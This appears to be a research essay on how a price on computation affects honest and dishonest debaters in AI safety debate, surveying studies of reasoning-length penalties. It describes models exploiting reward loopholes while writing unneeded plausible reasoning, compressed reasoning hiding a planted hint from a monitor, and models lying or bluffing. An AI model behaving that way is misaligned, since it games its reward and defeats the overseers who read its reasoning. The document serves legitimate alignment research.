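Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't penalize computation in prover–estimator debate, so the following figures are arithmetic based on their theorem, not their own results. An honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average. This minimum is small because the stakes must start low enough to grow in every round. For ρ = 2 and ten levels of splitting, it is 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048 of a point. A dishonest Alice earns roughly nothing if Bob judges her accurately.

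Suppose the developer deducts one point per million tokens. A debater then loses 1/2,048 of a point for every 488 tokens. An honest Alice answers 40 subclaims on her way down the tree, so she can use about 12 more tokens than a liar on each. If finding the right answer, splitting it in a stable way and checking Bob's numbers takes more than that, the deduction cancels her reward. The table shows how quickly this allowance shrinks as arguments become deeper or less stable.

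| Levels of splitting | Extra tokens honesty can afford, ρ = 2 | Extra tokens honesty can afford, ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62,500 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 488 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.48 | less than a millionth |

Raising all the rewards doesn't help by itself. Multiplying them by 2,048 has the same effect as dividing λ by 2,048, since only the ratio of the rewards to λ matters.

Against an accurate Bob, Alice also has a lazy strategy that does better than lying. She guesses whether the claim is true, writes down any subclaims, and says that each of Bob's probabilities is about right. She makes no bets, so she loses nothing and gains only the opening reward, which she gets whenever her guess is correct. If she is right half the time, she earns 1/4,096 of a point on average. An honest Alice earns only 1/4,096 more, which is enough to offset the penalty for 244 extra tokens.

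Bob has the same reason to save computation, and he faces the same limit. Suppose Alice is right, every subclaim is true, and the three-of-four rule from the earlier example applies. A lying Bob can then halve his error at every level by spreading his doubt evenly over the subclaims, using a fixed formula and without reading any of them. If he starts by declaring her answer certainly false, his error on the last claim after ten levels is only 1/1,024, and Alice wins that fraction of a point.

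If Bob had been accurate from the start, he would have lost the opening reward of 1/2,048. So accuracy is worth 1/2,048 of a point to him here. If the penalty for the computation behind it is larger than that, he does better with the formula, even if Alice checks every number he gives.

Alice has little reason to check them all. While Bob is accurate, checking gains her nothing and still uses tokens. If she stops, he can contradict her at no risk, and she has to start checking again. Even when Bob's computation is free, he prefers accuracy only if he expects her to check more than half the time. Irving and colleagues worried about a similar cycle in 2018. Training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader might break the cycle, because she would commit to checking before Bob chose his strategy. The checks would still use up part of her 1/2,048.

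The bound on Bob's circuit gives a separate estimate of how small the penalty on his computation has to be. The bound grows as 1/η², where η is the margin he leaves a liar, so halving the margin takes four times as much computation. If his computation grew this way, a penalized Bob would stop improving once his total penalty reached half of η. For the error tolerance used earlier, ε = 0.05, η is about 0.000024, so his total penalty would have to be less than 0.000012 points. If the penalty per unit of computation were a thousand times higher, he would settle for a margin ten times as large, and a liar could earn up to half of what the honest Alice is guaranteed. If it were a million times higher, the margin would be five times her guaranteed reward. A Bob who needs less computation than the bound could tolerate a higher penalty per unit.

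A developer can avoid the problem by capping computation instead of penalizing it, an alternative Christiano and colleagues mention for their reporters. If each debater has a fixed allowance and unused tokens earn nothing, neither gains by stopping early. Honest play still has to fit within the allowance, though, and Bob's strategy may need many times Alice's computation, so equal allowances could leave him unable to answer her. Some experiments have instead trained language models with a direct penalty on the amount of reasoning, which leaves an incentive to stop early.

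## Language models trained with a price on reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers pay for every token of it. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) lists several ways to shorten it. Developers can reward brevity during reinforcement learning, fine-tune the model on short solutions, or prompt it to skip the reasoning. Accuracy can stay high with this last method.

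Many models also have an effort setting. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes Non-Think, High and Max modes, and both sizes of the model did better on knowledge tests with more effort. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic's effort parameter controls how deeply a model reasons, while the model determines when to think and how much on each request. Choosing a low setting reduces the computation used for one answer, whereas training with a reward for brevity changes the model itself and may change which answers it tends to give.

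### How the reward counts tokens

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three such rewards in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with known answers.

ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed limit and gives one point if the correct answer appears before the cutoff. Shortening a response that is already well under the limit does not increase its score.

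L1 puts a target length in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and subtracts the same small amount from the reward for every token above or below it.

The group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem. For a correct response,

reward = 1 + β × (0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)).

A wrong response scores 0 instead of 1, and it can lose points for length but never gain any for brevity. The table uses an invented β of 0.2 and a group of responses ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

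| Length in tokens | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Even the slowest correct answer earns more than any wrong one, but training responds to average reward. If quick answers are right 60 per cent of the time, they earn an average of 0.6 × 1.10 = 0.66. Slow answers that are right 70 per cent of the time earn 0.7 × 0.90 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.60, so training favours the quick, less accurate answers. Slow answers would have to be right more than 76 per cent of the time to earn more than quick ones.

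These rewards depend on an answer key. If a judge's verdict replaced the key, as in debate, a false answer that convinced the judge in 1,000 tokens would earn 1.10, while a true answer that needed 5,000 tokens to do so would earn 0.90.

### What the model stops writing

A penalty on tokens could remove text that doesn't improve the answer. It could also remove checks that occasionally catch an error, or reward a false answer more because it takes fewer tokens.

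There is good evidence that models write a lot of unnecessary text. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studies passages where a model reconfirms something it already had right. Suppressing the words that usually open these passages, without retraining, shortened the output of five models by between 8.4 and 18.7 per cent while roughly preserving performance. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) argues that length penalties lower accuracy and adds a different signal to the reward. Across four models and seven benchmarks, this made answers 30 per cent shorter and raised accuracy by 4 per cent.

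Checks are harder to judge because most change nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) cites earlier work in which checks rarely changed a model's candidate answer, and recommends checking thoroughly only where errors are likely. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves that self-checking, even with a weak checker, improves accuracy as long as the checker's errors stay within limits.

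A per-token penalty applies equally to a check that is rarely useful and a sentence that is never useful. If a correct answer earns one point, a 500-token check that corrects one answer in 50 adds 0.02 points on average, and any penalty above 0.02 points per 500 tokens outweighs that gain. On hard problems where the same check corrected one answer in five, it would be worth keeping at any penalty below 0.2 points per 500 tokens.

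Badly designed rewards can remove nearly all of a model's reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) reports that when developers add a reward for brevity to the reward for a correct answer, the number of tokens can fall drastically while the total reward keeps rising, a pattern it calls length collapse. This can happen because a short wrong answer still earns the brevity reward, so guessing immediately earns the most reward on problems the model is likely to fail. The paper proposes rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct.

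### Does the remaining reasoning still explain the answer?

For prover–estimator debates in which Alice knows more than Bob, Irving's remedy was to let Bob read her reasoning. This helps only if the reasoning shows what led to her answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested in two ways whether reasoning does show this.

The measure of faithfulness is how much a model's reasoning helps others predict its answers to similar questions. Other language models saw a question and the trained model's answer, with and without its chain of thought, and predicted its answer to a related question. If the chain of thought raises their accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it removes 10 of the 30 points of error and scores 33 per cent. The questions included predicting diabetes from patient records and deciding whom a self-driving car should spare.

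| Model and reward | Reasoning shortened by | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | fell from 38.4% to about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, group penalty | 75% | fell from 32.7% to 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, group penalty | 65% | rose from 29.8% to 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | 42% | no loss |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | 29% | no loss |

The faithfulness score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and reward. Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the loss to less consistent answers. Before training, Olmo3-7B nearly always based its diabetes predictions on the patient's glucose level. After training with a medium L1 budget, its explanations still named glucose, but its answers no longer followed it reliably, and the faithfulness score on those questions dropped from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency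 (0.87) and only weakly with changes in length (0.46).

This is a drawback of efficiency training, but it isn't evidence that the models dropped their checks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how much the answers varied, not how often the models verified a step.

Their other test inserted text that might sway the model, such as a hint about the user's politics or a claim that most doctors choose a certain wrong answer. A monitor, another language model, read only the reasoning and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. For hints about the user's views, the monitor did almost as well with reasoning up to 70 per cent shorter. For the medical questions, its score fell only slightly on most trained models, but with a budget of 512 tokens it dropped by more than 0.2 on all three models, where 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

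In one medical question, the correct drug was dantrolene, and the added sentence said that doctors usually choose cyproheptadine. Both the original Qwen3-8B and the version trained with L1 picked cyproheptadine. The original gave the added sentence as its reason. The trained model, running on the smallest budget, argued briefly for the same drug on clinical grounds and did not mention the added sentence.

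The monitor's score depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning, relative to the original model, than on the reasoning's final length. Olmo3-7B with the smallest budget wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet the monitor scored 0.49 on Olmo3-7B and 0.83 on Qwen3-8B.

Earlier results cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues conflict. MacDermott and colleagues found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitoring, although the models learned to reason in Chinese to get around it. Kaufmann and colleagues found in toy tasks that a penalty on reasoning above a fixed length made monitoring harder.

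### Does a lie take more tokens than the truth?

Penalising reasoning tokens in training favours whichever answer takes fewer of them. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) asked three models 210 multiple-choice questions. They told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or somebody who answers without caring what is true. The table gives the number of reasoning tokens for each role as a multiple of the truth-teller's, calculated from the paper's percentages.

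| Model | Liar | Indifferent to truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Gemma also skipped reasoning in 28.4 per cent of its truthful answers, but in only 5.8 per cent of its lies. Lies and truths took about the same number of tokens only when Gemma reasoned about matters of fact.

The models' reasoning suggests why lying took longer. When told to lie, they often worked out the correct answer, ruled it out, and then chose among the other three. They used some of the extra tokens for other things, such as working out what the role required or considering whether the instruction was a safety test.

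As truth-tellers, the models got at least 99.9 per cent of the questions right, so the truth was easy for them to find. A liar who must find the truth before avoiding it always does more work than someone who just reports it. Alice bluffs about the 600-digit number without first finding the truth.

The indifferent role is closer to a bluff, and Morales and colleagues had expected it to take the fewest tokens, but it took at least about as many as lying. The models played the role very differently, with GPT-OSS-120B still choosing the correct answer 76.1 per cent of the time and Gemma only 11.9 per cent. The prompt also told them to think carefully, which conflicts with being indifferent to the truth, and Morales and colleagues acknowledge that this contradiction may account for some of the extra reasoning.

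Models also seem to reason longer before misleading someone unprompted. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play simple two-player games where they could message the other player. A model might choose option A and write that it had chosen B. The four models that produced reasoning traces wrote significantly longer traces before messages that misstated their choice. This analysis was added after the main experiment, and a situation that invites deception may also take more thought for other reasons.

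Some deceptive answers are shorter than honest ones. Morales and colleagues cite a 2024 hackathon report in which GPT-3.5-turbo used fewer tokens when it deceived, though that model has no separate reasoning, so the count covers only the visible answer. Deceiving by omission can also save words. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant knows that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. When she asks how the preparations are going, the deceptive reply praises them in 34 words, while the truthful one also mentions the leak and takes 83.

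*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that false answers were longer on average than correct ones, and that simple length statistics often detected them about as well as more sophisticated methods. *The First Token Knows* (2026) also notes that wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident. These are honest mistakes, not attempts to deceive, so their length doesn't measure how much computation deception takes.

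### Changing the length instead of measuring it

These studies measure how much a model wrote when it lied. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how long models deliberated and recorded what they chose. The models faced dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's analysis when doing so would lose you a raise. Models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families had to answer at once or first deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

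The models favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time when they answered immediately. Deliberation made them more likely to choose it, and longer deliberation generally had a larger effect. Rewording the dilemma or sampling a new answer often turned a dishonest choice into an honest one, but rarely the reverse.

This suggests that a penalty on reasoning could make models less honest even if each lie takes extra tokens, because it would cut the deliberation that leads them away from lying. But Yuan and colleagues set the length of the reasoning with a prompt and didn't train the models to be brief. Taylor and Bergen, by contrast, found that in a competitive game where misleading the other player could be advantageous, the reasoning versions of two models misstated their choices much more often than the versions without reasoning training. Extra reasoning may help a model recognise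 that honesty is the better choice, or that a lie would benefit it.

### When a shortcut needs less reasoning

The clearest evidence that cheating can take less computation comes from an experiment that did not penalize long reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and programming tasks with deliberate loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared disguised as the problem's ID number. In others, the checker accepted any negative number. In one version of the programming task, the checker accepted any program that contained the word "else".

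The models learned to use the loopholes. Wang and colleagues measured how much of their reasoning the models needed by cutting it off at different points and making them answer immediately. A model that used a loophole could earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, while a model that solved the problems needed nearly all of it. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, stopped writing any reasoning once it had learned the "else" trick. Larger models kept writing plausible reasoning that they didn't need, so its length didn't reveal that they were using a loophole.

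Adding a length penalty to this experiment would probably favour the loophole further, because a cheating model could delete its unnecessary working and lose nothing, while an honest one would have to accept either the penalty or a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

The experiments show that training can remove useless text and that heavy compression can hide a bad influence on an answer. They give only indirect evidence that training also removes useful checks. None of them shows a model switching to a false answer because the penalty discouraged the reasoning needed for the true one, although the loophole experiment shows how that could happen.

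### Debaters with a price on computation

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters with a penalty for computation. The closest is probably *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which trained models on debates with a limit of 256 tokens. The models became more accurate, and the gains persisted when the limit rose to 512. Without a limit, their responses were 22 to 36 per cent shorter than before training. However, the experiment used a limit rather than a penalty, and the rise in overall accuracy doesn't show whether the limit hindered the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

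Existing debate experiments also tend to count both sides' tokens together, so they don't show how many the honest side used. Elasky and colleagues report about 60,300 tokens for a full debate between their largest Qwen debaters and 30,600 for opening statements alone.

A direct test could start from the Google DeepMind set-up, in which one model plays both Alice and Bob before a weaker judge. Researchers would train several copies with different penalties per token, including zero, and compare how often the true side wins. They would also ask each trained model the same questions outside the debate, without a token penalty, to find out what it knows.

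| Main effect of the price | Flaws Bob finds | Answers in debate and alone |
|---|---|---|
| Useless text disappears | As many as before | Both as accurate as before |
| Checks disappear | Fewer | Both less accurate |
| Bluffing pays better | Fewer, with more false accusations | Right when asked alone, wrong in debate |

Another group should train under a fixed cap on reasoning that produces the same average length. If the cap did less damage than the price, the incentive to stop early would probably explain the difference, because both groups would have used about the same amount of computation.

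The planted bug from the earlier proposal, which makes a program fail when the hash of its input ends in a given number of binary zeros, would show how many zeros it takes for a penalty on reasoning to stop Bob from searching. Suppose Bob earns one point for exposing the bug and loses 0.0001 points for each input he tries. With 10 zeros, he loses about 0.10 points on average. With 13 he loses 0.82, and with 14 he loses 1.64, more than he earns for exposing the bug, so a Bob who maximises his reward stops looking. Cutting the penalty to a tenth raises that threshold only to 17 zeros, and Alice can add a zero with almost no extra work.
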